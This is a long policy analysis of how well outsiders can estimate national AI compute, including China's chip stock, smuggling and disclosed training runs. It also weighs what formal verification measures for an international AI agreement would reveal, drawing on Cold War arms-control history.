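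Many investors also seem to have misread the $5.6 million. It covers only the final training run, with chips priced at rental rates. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Cheaper training also does not mean companies will buy fewer chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that they would spend the savings on training better models. Nvidia's share price mostly recovered within months.

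Officials made a different mistake when the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. They expected Chinese customers to be left with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design something better that complied with the rules. Nvidia instead took finished A100s and blew tiny fuses on them, which slowed the connections between chips without reducing their processing power. It also made the H800 with minor changes to the H100. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the loophole until October 2023. Officials therefore knew that good chips were reaching China, but they had misjudged how a company would respond to the rules, and probably what Chinese engineers could do with slower connections.

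### Anthropic's training runs

In December 2026 Anthropic said that public estimates of the computation used to train its models had typically been too high. It disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that were the most capable available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), and in posts by a co-founder, Sam McCandlish.

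Anthropic had made a similar correction before. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic had contacted him to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quickly revised his figures for the Opus 4 models. He had guessed that each took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers, the work of about 50,000 H100s. He now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers and about half as many chips. An H100 does 16-bit calculations at half the speed of 8-bit ones, so his estimate falls to about a quarter of the old figure, or 0.75 × 10²⁶. Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and he suspects that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶.

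The time a training run takes is:

Training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

At 16-bit precision an H100 can perform 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40% of that is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s, 146 days on DeepSeek's reported 20,000, and three days on the million or so H100 equivalents at Stargate Abilene. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can detect. Both the United States and China could train dozens of such models at once, so knowing a country's total number of chips does little to establish whether it could train one.

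Total compute still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and train models by trial and error. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A rival who knew that total could estimate fairly well how many ideas Anthropic could test and how many customers it could serve, but not how good its next model would be.

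Compute is also an unreliable guide to capability. Much of a model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss. Yet GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scores 142.5. The difference comes from o1's later training in reasoning, which Epoch AI thinks probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. An analyst who knew only the total compute would have expected the two models to be about equally good.

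Comparing chips from different makers requires another conversion. In the transcript, Liang equated DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds that four to one is reasonable for running finished models but puts the ratio at eight or ten to one for training a leading model. At those ratios, the 16,000 chips would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's.

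If outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, they probably also underestimated what a rival could achieve with a given number of chips. This applies to China only to the extent that its developers' methods are as efficient, which they may be. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, though the company has not disclosed how much text it used. The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, so a laboratory needs far more chips than that run alone would suggest.

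Kaplan's essay also provides a check on estimates based on released models. In November 2026, Anthropic's best released model was Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4 on the same index. One internal model had reached 181.8 in September, and another reached 186.3 in November. Anthropic's best released score had risen by 9.5 points in the five months since June, so at that pace the November internal model was three to four months ahead of Fable 5.2. That lead is about the same as the gap between the best downloadable Chinese model and the best American model on sale.

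### Which errors were largest

| Estimate | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1961 | Intent | More than 100 times too high |
| 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs in September 1961 | Count | 2.5 to 6 times too high |
| No Soviet missiles in Cuba | Intent | Wrong within a month |
| Years before Nvidia had a good legal chip for China | Intent | Wrong within months |
| 50,000 H100s at DeepSeek | Count | About 2 times too high by SemiAnalysis's list, more than 5 by the transcript |
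| 3 × 10²⁶ operations for an Opus 4 model | Conversion | About 4 times too high, by Nesov's revision |

The types overlap. The 1958 missile forecast also overrated the R-7 as a weapon, and Nesov's error was partly about how many chips Anthropic had used.

The count errors are similar to the fivefold range for smuggled chips and larger than the errors of the satellite method for data centers, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 for most sites. Even errors this large would not change who leads in compute, because the United States has about eight times as many H100e as China has within its borders and would still be ahead if China's true total were six times the estimate. Conversion errors matter more for comparing models, because Chinese models are only months behind and a fourfold error in the compute a model needs could easily be equivalent to a gap of that size.

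### Cases that never came to light

These cases are a biased sample, because an estimate can be checked only if the truth comes out. The American government declassified its missile estimates decades later, someone leaked the DeepSeek transcript, and Anthropic chose to publish. An estimate that missed a well-hidden program would not appear in the table. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons program that Western governments badly underestimated. They learned its scale largely because a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

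Motives for disclosure may also make overestimates more common among the known cases than among all estimates. Anthropic wants regulators to put less weight on the 10²⁶ threshold in some American laws, so it gained from showing that its models fall below that threshold. A company with more compute than its rivals suspected might prefer not to correct them.

Other selection effects make outside analysts look worse than they are. People remember the missile gap and the DeepSeek shock because they were embarrassing, while historians seldom write about accurate estimates. Nobody knows how many accurate estimates there were, so the cases give a fair idea of how estimates go wrong but almost no idea of how often they do.

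## What would formal verification reveal that rivals cannot already infer?

Formal verification would mostly reveal how a country uses its chips, how its developers train their models and what their unreleased models can do. It would add less about how many chips a country has, except in China, where outsiders have located only a small share of them. A rival would learn much less if inspectors reported only whether a state was complying, but most of the tools for limiting reports in this way are not ready.

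### What each measure would disclose

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check that the declared uses of large groups of chips follow the rules and make sure there are no undeclared uses. Ruling out undeclared uses means accounting for the chips in known data centers and looking for hidden ones.

The table compares the main proposals. The last column is a rough rating of the harm a rival could do with the unfiltered information.

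| Measure | What it checks | What outsiders already know | What would be new | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site declarations | Where the large data centers are and who owns them | Sites with about 46% of the world's AI compute, but a much smaller share of China's | The other sites, and perhaps their users | Low to moderate |
| Chip registers | How many chips of each type a country has, and where | National totals, to within a factor of about two | Exact totals, including smuggled chips | Low for the total, high for smuggled chips |
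| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are really there | The buildings, their cooling and their approximate power | Chip types, network layout and empty space | Moderate |
| Power sensors | How hard the chips are working | The most power a site can use | Hourly use, idle time and breakdowns | Moderate |
| Network taps | What data the chips send and receive | Almost nothing | The size and type of each job, and possibly customers' data and model weights | Very high |
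| Re-running declared workloads | Whether the chips did what the operator declared | Whatever developers publish | Training code, data and methods | Very high |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records are complete and honest | Researchers' names, careers and papers | Unrecorded projects, failed experiments and internal organization | High |
| Tests of unreleased models | Whether a model has dangerous abilities | Results that developers choose to announce | How good the best internal models are | High |

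Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to bring most existing chips under monitoring by declaring them when they join an agreement. An American declaration would mostly add the addresses of chips whose owners are already publicly known, while a Chinese one could reveal whole sites that were previously unknown. A list of addresses would help a rival that wanted to sabotage data centers, but the largest ones are easy to find without it.

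A chip register could be awkward for China even if Beijing did not mind revealing the total number of chips. If the register included serial numbers, Washington could use them to identify the smugglers' suppliers, much as Gigabyte traced the servers reportedly found in Shanghai. Inspectors could attach new tags instead, but then they could not compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, which is one of the best ways to check whether it is complete.

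Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple way to check such a register. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could start immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but points out that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

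Chips could instead report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and a fast reply to one of them would show that the chip was nearby. This might disclose only the general area and would not require a visit. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors using power sensors would struggle to identify a job if a state was trying to deceive them, unless they could first see some of the code and learn what undisguised jobs look like. Baker and colleagues therefore use the sensors mainly to estimate the total computing a site has done, which inspectors can compare with the jobs it has declared.

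A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Some proposals put taps between the chips, while *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts them where data enters and leaves a cluster. The raw traffic there would include customers' questions and the model's answers. It could also include the model's weights if a developer moved the model to another site, and a rival with the weights could run the model.

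To check a declared training run, inspectors could take the model as it stood at one point in training, repeat the next few steps and see whether they got the same result. They would need the training code, the data and the weights, which are what a competing laboratory would most want.

Interviews are simpler to arrange and, as Baker and colleagues note, have precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work against people prepared to lie. Engineers can design a sensor to take only one measurement, but it is much harder to keep a researcher under questioning from revealing more than one fact. A hostile intelligence service could also use the meeting to look for recruits.

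Formal tests could add information even about models already on sale. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify that the model a company served to customers was the one it had evaluated. For unreleased models, a rival would learn directly from a test score how large the hidden part of a country's lead was.

### How much of the computing inspectors would have to explain

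An agreement that restricts only a few very large training runs could still require inspectors to look at almost everything a country's AI chips do. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which an operator keeps a record of each chip's work and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can:

Unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work or idleness

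The operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose an agreement bans undeclared runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. The 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China provide almost 16 billion H100-hours a year, so inspectors would have to explain more than 99.5% of that time to rule out a forbidden run by accounting alone. In the United States, which has about eight times as much compute, they would have to explain more than 99.9%.

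These percentages assume that a cheat could combine spare hours from many data centers into one run. That is difficult today, but developers are getting better at training a model across several sites. If the limit were ten times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, inspectors in China would need to explain only about 96%. Either way, they would have to account for more than a handful of famous training runs, including ordinary commercial work, such as answering customers' questions, and whatever the intelligence agencies were doing on the same chips.

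Making some chips physically unsuitable for large training runs would shrink the task. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers but not to coordinate a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Inspectors would have to check the cables regularly, and the operator could no longer freely switch those chips to training.

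### Coe and Vaynman's theory

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often reject arms control because the inspections would reveal too much. Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other offers it something in return for restraint. The first state will comply only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is:

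Chance that cheating comes to light × reward for complying ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × gain from success − cost of trying

Cheating comes to light if the monitoring state detects it, or if it succeeds and the new weapons become obvious. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret program has a 10% chance of success in each period, success is worth 50, trying costs 1 and the reward for complying is 10. The expected gain from trying is then 4, which is 40% of the reward for complying, so cheating must come to light at least 40% of the time to be deterred. Success accounts for 10 of those 40 percentage points, so the monitoring state has to detect about a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth 100, it would have to detect almost 90% of them. The more a state could gain from a secret lead in AI, the more closely its rival would need to watch it.

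This condition sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because if inspections reveal too many weaknesses, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. When satellites and spies can provide the minimum by themselves, the two sides can make a deal without inspections, and the maximum does not matter.

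Coe and Vaynman's theory applies to AI with one adjustment, because it concerns information that gives a rival a military advantage, while many secrets in a data center are commercial. A company could lose billions of dollars if a competitor copied its training methods, even if the military balance stayed the same. Its government would probably want to prevent that, so the maximum level of openness for AI may be lower than the military risk alone suggests.

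### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, including the years after the Gulf War of 1991, when American intelligence could not establish on its own whether Iraq had stopped developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspections thorough enough to settle the question would have had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs but also protected him from assassination. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it had something to hide, but it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. A state that refuses to let inspectors into an AI laboratory might also have reasons other than cheating.

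Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build and the work was hard to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor it. Limits on air forces would have needed inspections because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

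During the Cold War, talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964. Similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellites had enabled each side to count the other's missile silos. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to count from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, then concluded it could not accept such inspections on its own territory.

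The two sides solved the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 by limiting what inspectors could see. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every departing truck for banned SS-20 missiles, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* The Americans had also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same but carried one.

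Some historians of arms control put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because the trade-off between openness and security is usually so severe. But their own account of the INF Treaty gives the historians some support. Soviet leaders began to accept inspections largely because they had decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger to hide waste and incompetence. Much of the Soviet change was therefore in what the leaders believed about the risk.

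### Whether AI is more like missiles or biotechnology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why some technologies are easier to limit than others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and how widely a country uses it for other purposes. Daley cites their comparison of missiles in silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits it may also see valuable commercial processes.

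These two properties cause different problems. Inspectors have to look more closely when civilian and military uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is part of many other activities. Nuclear technology has the first problem but less of the second, because reactors and enrichment plants do only a few things. That helps explain why many states accept intrusive nuclear inspections. Drones and cyber weapons have both problems, and states have made almost no agreements to limit them.

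Daley places large AI data centers between missile silos and biotechnology because they are easy to recognize but their purpose is not. Which comparison fits better depends on what an agreement restricts. A limit on the number of chips is closer to a limit on missiles or battleships, since a rival can already estimate the total and inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing. A limit on training is closer to a limit on biotechnology, because permitted and forbidden jobs run on the same machines and can look alike from outside.

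### What a rival could learn from narrow data

Negotiators might respond by giving inspectors only a few harmless facts. Daley argues that this protection will weaken as analysis improves, because AI systems good at detecting forbidden training will also be good at inferring other things from the same data.

Suppose a laboratory sends a short confirmation whenever a declared job ends. The message contains nothing about the job, but the dates show how often the laboratory runs experiments. If the messages stop while the site's power use stays high, a rival may guess that a long training run has begun. The rival could then estimate when the next model will appear by comparing earlier runs with release dates. Daley also mentions reports of chip outages, which could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can keep these records and analyze them again in ten years with better tools.

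Repeated questions are another danger. One answer to "Did this run use more than 10²⁶ operations?" reveals little, but an inspector who could choose a new threshold each time could halve the range of possible operation counts with every question. After ten questions, the range would be about a thousandth of its original size. The parties can prevent this by fixing the thresholds in advance.

They can also hide the timing by sending one confirmation every Monday, whether or not any job has ended, but this delays warnings. Daley wants a monitoring system to detect a forbidden run before the developer finishes training the model, because afterward the developer can copy it. A weekly report may be fast enough for a run that takes three months, but a quarterly one would not be.

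Daley fears a vicious circle. A state worried about spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival becomes less sure of the state's compliance and demands more access, which worries the state further. This is plausible, and partly fits the history of nuclear test ban talks. However, Daley does not measure how much a rival could learn from any particular set of reports, and the rival could draw some of the same inferences without an agreement. A government that can measure a data center's heat or intercept its communications may already know when a long computing run begins.

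Daley's remedy is a design requirement called filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore the rest. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed.

### Checks that disclose only compliance

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector who measured a warhead's radiation in detail could learn its design, so the American national laboratories developed information barriers, which keep the sensitive data from inspectors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes how these systems measure a warhead and compare it with a "golden copy", a warhead that the parties have already accepted as genuine. The measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove that none of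 the sensitive part can leak.

AI inspectors could use digital fingerprints, called hashes, in a similar way. A program computes a hash, a short string of characters, from a file of any size. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a large file from its hash. A developer could hand over hashes of its training data and weights as the work went on. Inspectors could later check the original files inside a secure facility to see whether the developer had changed anything.

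Fingerprints do not protect information that is easy to guess. If China published only the fingerprint of its total number of chips, a rival could calculate the fingerprint of each number from one to ten million until it found a match, which would take an ordinary computer seconds. Adding a long random number before making the fingerprint prevents this.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) combines fingerprints with a protected area of a processor, which runs an agreed program and certifies which program it ran. The inspector receives the audit's result but not the code or data. But both sides have to trust the protected area, and the developer can run many audits and present only the favorable ones. An agreement could address selective reporting by requiring developers to register each audit before it starts.

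A zero-knowledge proof offers stronger protection because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of statement that such proofs can now cover:

- A particular model, which the developer has already fingerprinted, produced a particular answer.
- The developer carried out every training step on the data and weights it declared.
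- The training has some required property, such as producing a model that reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor.

Proving a score can take the same amount of computation however many steps the training took. Proving every step takes much more. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds that for computations that must consult an outside source as they run, there are mathematical limits on how little computation checking can take, even when privacy isn't required.

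These proofs also cover only the jobs a state submits. Even a perfect proof that one training run followed the rules does not rule out another run on other chips, so inspectors would still need the chip register and the accounting of chip-hours.

Other proposals combine special hardware with secure computers. Harack and colleagues would install monitoring devices in data centers and have a jointly verified data center analyze the results privately. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Each side would repeat the declared work on computers it trusts, and the system would cross-check the results and control their release. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the inspected state relies on this system to release only a report in an agreed format, and treats the design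 as a stopgap until zero-knowledge proofs become practical.

Daley cites a minimal-disclosure study that measured how much information leaked in six bounded verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. These results do not show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state, which could ask many questions, combine the answers and add what it knew from satellites and spies. Safeguards inside the system cannot limit what an intelligence agency infers from other sources.

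False alarms are another problem. If a system checks 100 sites every week and wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, it will produce about one false alarm a week. Inspectors cannot tell from a "not compliant" result whether the cause was cheating or a broken sensor, so they will ask to see more. A system that reveals almost nothing in normal operation could therefore reveal a good deal over a year, unless the parties agree in advance on what each alarm entitles an inspector to see.

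The measures that best protect secrets are the least ready. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify detailed rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement made in 2027 would probably have to rely more on inspectors and interviews than one made in 2032, so it would expose more. Uppsala University (2026) expects AI oversight to remain selective and less intrusive than the strictest arms control, partly because deep access to models and training data is hard to justify.

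### A private estimate and a confirmed number

Even a declaration that adds little new information can change what a state knows. One example is the SALT II treaty of 1979, which was meant to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The United States had been counting Soviet missile launchers by satellite for years. During the earlier SALT I talks, the delegations worked mostly from American figures for Soviet forces, and the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss such details in front of the Soviet civilians.

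For SALT II, Soviet officials formally declared that, as of June 18, 1979, they had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 for submarine missiles and 156 heavy bombers, or 2,504 in total. Vladimir Semyonov, the chief Soviet negotiator, reportedly told his American counterpart that the exchange had repealed 400 years of Russian history, even though Washington already knew most of the figures.

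The statement gave both sides the same starting point for cuts. SALT II set a limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254. With separate counts, the two sides could have disputed that number. American officials could also compare the declaration with their satellite images. A close match suggested that both governments were counting the same things in the same way, while a large gap would have been evidence of deception or of a disagreement about the rules. A government that has only its own estimate cannot detect a lie this way, because its rival has made no claim to check.

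Confirmation also changes who can use a number. An American official who mentioned a secret satellite count risked revealing how good the satellites were, but anyone could quote the Soviet declaration. The declaration made the figure common knowledge between the two governments, and it let Soviet officials who had never seen the data discuss it.

A confirmed chip count would have similar effects. Washington may already have a good private estimate of China's compute, and Beijing may suspect it does, but neither can rely on the other accepting its figure. If China declared 1.2 million H100e and American intelligence believed the number was 1.8 million, the Americans would have a specific discrepancy to investigate. If the numbers agreed, officials on both sides would find it harder to exaggerate or play down China's strength. The claim that verification would add little is therefore more convincing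 about what each government believes privately than about what the two can establish together.

An agreement could also improve private estimates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that treaties from SALT I to New START banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows this language for AI. If negotiators also banned deliberate concealment, as SALT I did, a state could not disguise a data center's cooling equipment to mislead a rival's analysts. The draft would require the inspecting agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. After the inspections in Iraq, some governments would doubt that this promise was enough.

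A confirmed number is useful only if the parties agree on what it includes. SALT II did not count the Backfire as a heavy bomber, so the Soviet total left it out, even though many Americans believed it could reach the United States. In an AI agreement, negotiators would have to decide whether a Chinese company's rented chips in Malaysia counted toward China's total, Malaysia's or both.

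## How far would verified chip counts change the estimates?

An exact count of the AI chips in China could show that the country has 25% less compute than the best public estimates, or 50% more. It would almost certainly not change which country is ahead, because the United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

### China's share at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate contains enough information to work out China's share of world compute. Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged diversion as about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so that legal and domestic stock was about 1.2 million H100e. It also describes its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly 3% of the world total, which was therefore about 22 million. The share is:

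China's share = (legal and domestic compute + smuggled compute) ÷ world compute

At the lower end of the smuggling interval, 290,000, China has 1.49 million of 22 million H100e, or about 7%. At the upper end, 1.6 million, it has 2.8 million, or about 13%. The 22 million already includes the smuggled chips, because their makers recorded them as sales to buyers elsewhere.

The 22 million is slightly too high because it comes from a rounded percentage. Epoch AI's sales data give 20.2 million. Such totals can contain large errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that a mistake in handling Oracle's chips had inflated the total in its ownership data by about a million H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling. Totals also go out of date quickly, since the world's stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of just over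 15 million in January 2026, based on older sales data. An analyst who divided China's end-of-year stock by that total would overstate China's share by about a third.

The 1.2 million figure looks about right. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and domestic production add up to 1.36 million, while China's total is 1.12 million in the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Most of the difference comes from smaller Chinese chip makers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 H100e from them, whereas Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in its Chinese total. But ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures largely from Epoch AI, so the agreement is not an independent check.

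The simple calculation also ignores the uncertainty in the legal and domestic part. The table uses ChinaTalk's ranges for the first two rows and Epoch AI's for the third.

| Part of China's stock | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
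| Total | About 2.0 million | About 1.5 to 3.0 million |

The range in the last row assumes that the three errors are independent and partly cancel. If they all went the same way, the range would be 1.2 to 3.3 million. Adding the smaller Chinese makers to the world total gives 20.4 million, so China's share is about 10% (range 7% to 15%). China's total is a little higher than ChinaTalk's 1.8 million because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is larger.

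A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to calculations on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, near the bottom of the range. A second ChinaTalk analyst used the work China's AI industry does, instead of chip sales, to estimate the country's compute at 2.8 million H100e, including chips rented abroad. That matches the supply-side total, and the two analysts did not compare notes until they had finished. Still, the second analyst says the method involves a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the answer is within a factor of ten.

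### Is the smuggling interval wide enough?

Some evidence from late 2026 suggests more smuggling than Epoch AI's median estimate. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, excluding the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Assuming that figure is IT power, it corresponds to about 1.2 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.85 million if they were all Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the same figure into as many as 1.5 million chips, which allows one kilowatt per chip and no power for the rest of the server.

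The 1.5 gigawatts includes chips that arrived in 2026, so it does not necessarily contradict an estimate for the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026. At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, that would buy about 620,000 H100e. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 gives about 1.3 million, which fits the 1.5 gigawatts.

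However, trade records can mislead. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China, partly because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next. Some of the servers also contain no AI chips, though Nanos and colleagues infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many do. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro price, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

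Reports about the Megaspeed network could support either lower or higher estimates. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of the 50,000 chips that were missing from its audit. But two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. That would be about half the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and nobody has tested the 240,000 figure in court.

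### What a perfect count would settle

A perfect count would replace the range of 1.5 to 3.0 million H100e with one number. Most of the improvement would come from counting the smuggled chips. If inspectors confirmed only the legal and domestic chips, the range would still be about 1.7 to 3.0 million. If they established only the number of smuggled chips, it would shrink to about 1.7 to 2.2 million. China could most easily declare its legal and domestic chips, but that would improve Washington's estimate less than declaring the smuggled ones, which China might be reluctant to do.

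The count would also have to list the type of each chip. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of its compute, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report on Epoch AI's customs data. A total without chip types would make China's share of compute look almost twice as large as it is.

The comparable figure for the United States is about 72%, which Epoch AI derives from customs records since 2022. The American share at the end of 2025 may have been slightly lower, because those records include the first half of 2026, when the United States obtained 78% of new compute. But Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at about 75%. Ownership data are similar, with five American companies owning 71% of the world's AI compute. At 72%, the United States had about 14.5 million H100e, 5 to 10 times as much as China across the range of estimates.

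This comparison is more reliable than the separate intervals might suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that errors in two owners' totals can be linked. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, for example, its estimates of both countries' Nvidia stocks are too high, and correcting them would change the ratio between the countries' totals less than it would change either total.

A count also goes out of date quickly. World compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. If China's stock grew at that rate, a perfect count would be off by a factor of two after seven months, an error as large as the whole range of uncertainty it had removed. Inspectors would have to repeat the count or track new chips as they arrived.

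Even a current count depends on which chips it includes. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into mainland China. Including them would add roughly 600,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

### Why capability is different

The published gap in capability is a few months. Unreleased models could widen that gap or, less probably, reverse it, whereas smuggled chips almost certainly cannot reverse the ranking in compute.

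A chip count would do little to reduce the uncertainty about unreleased models. Suppose inspectors found that China had 3.0 million H100e instead of 2.0 million. Its released models' scores would not change. Analysts would learn that Chinese developers had more compute for their next models, which suggests faster progress, but also that they had probably needed more compute to build the existing ones, which suggests slower progress. The forecast might therefore not change much.

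A national total also doesn't show how much compute the best developer has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost as much as the estimate for all of China. About half went to research and training and half to serving customers. China's stock is divided among many companies. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, describe dozens of competing model developers and say that much of the compute goes to running finished models.

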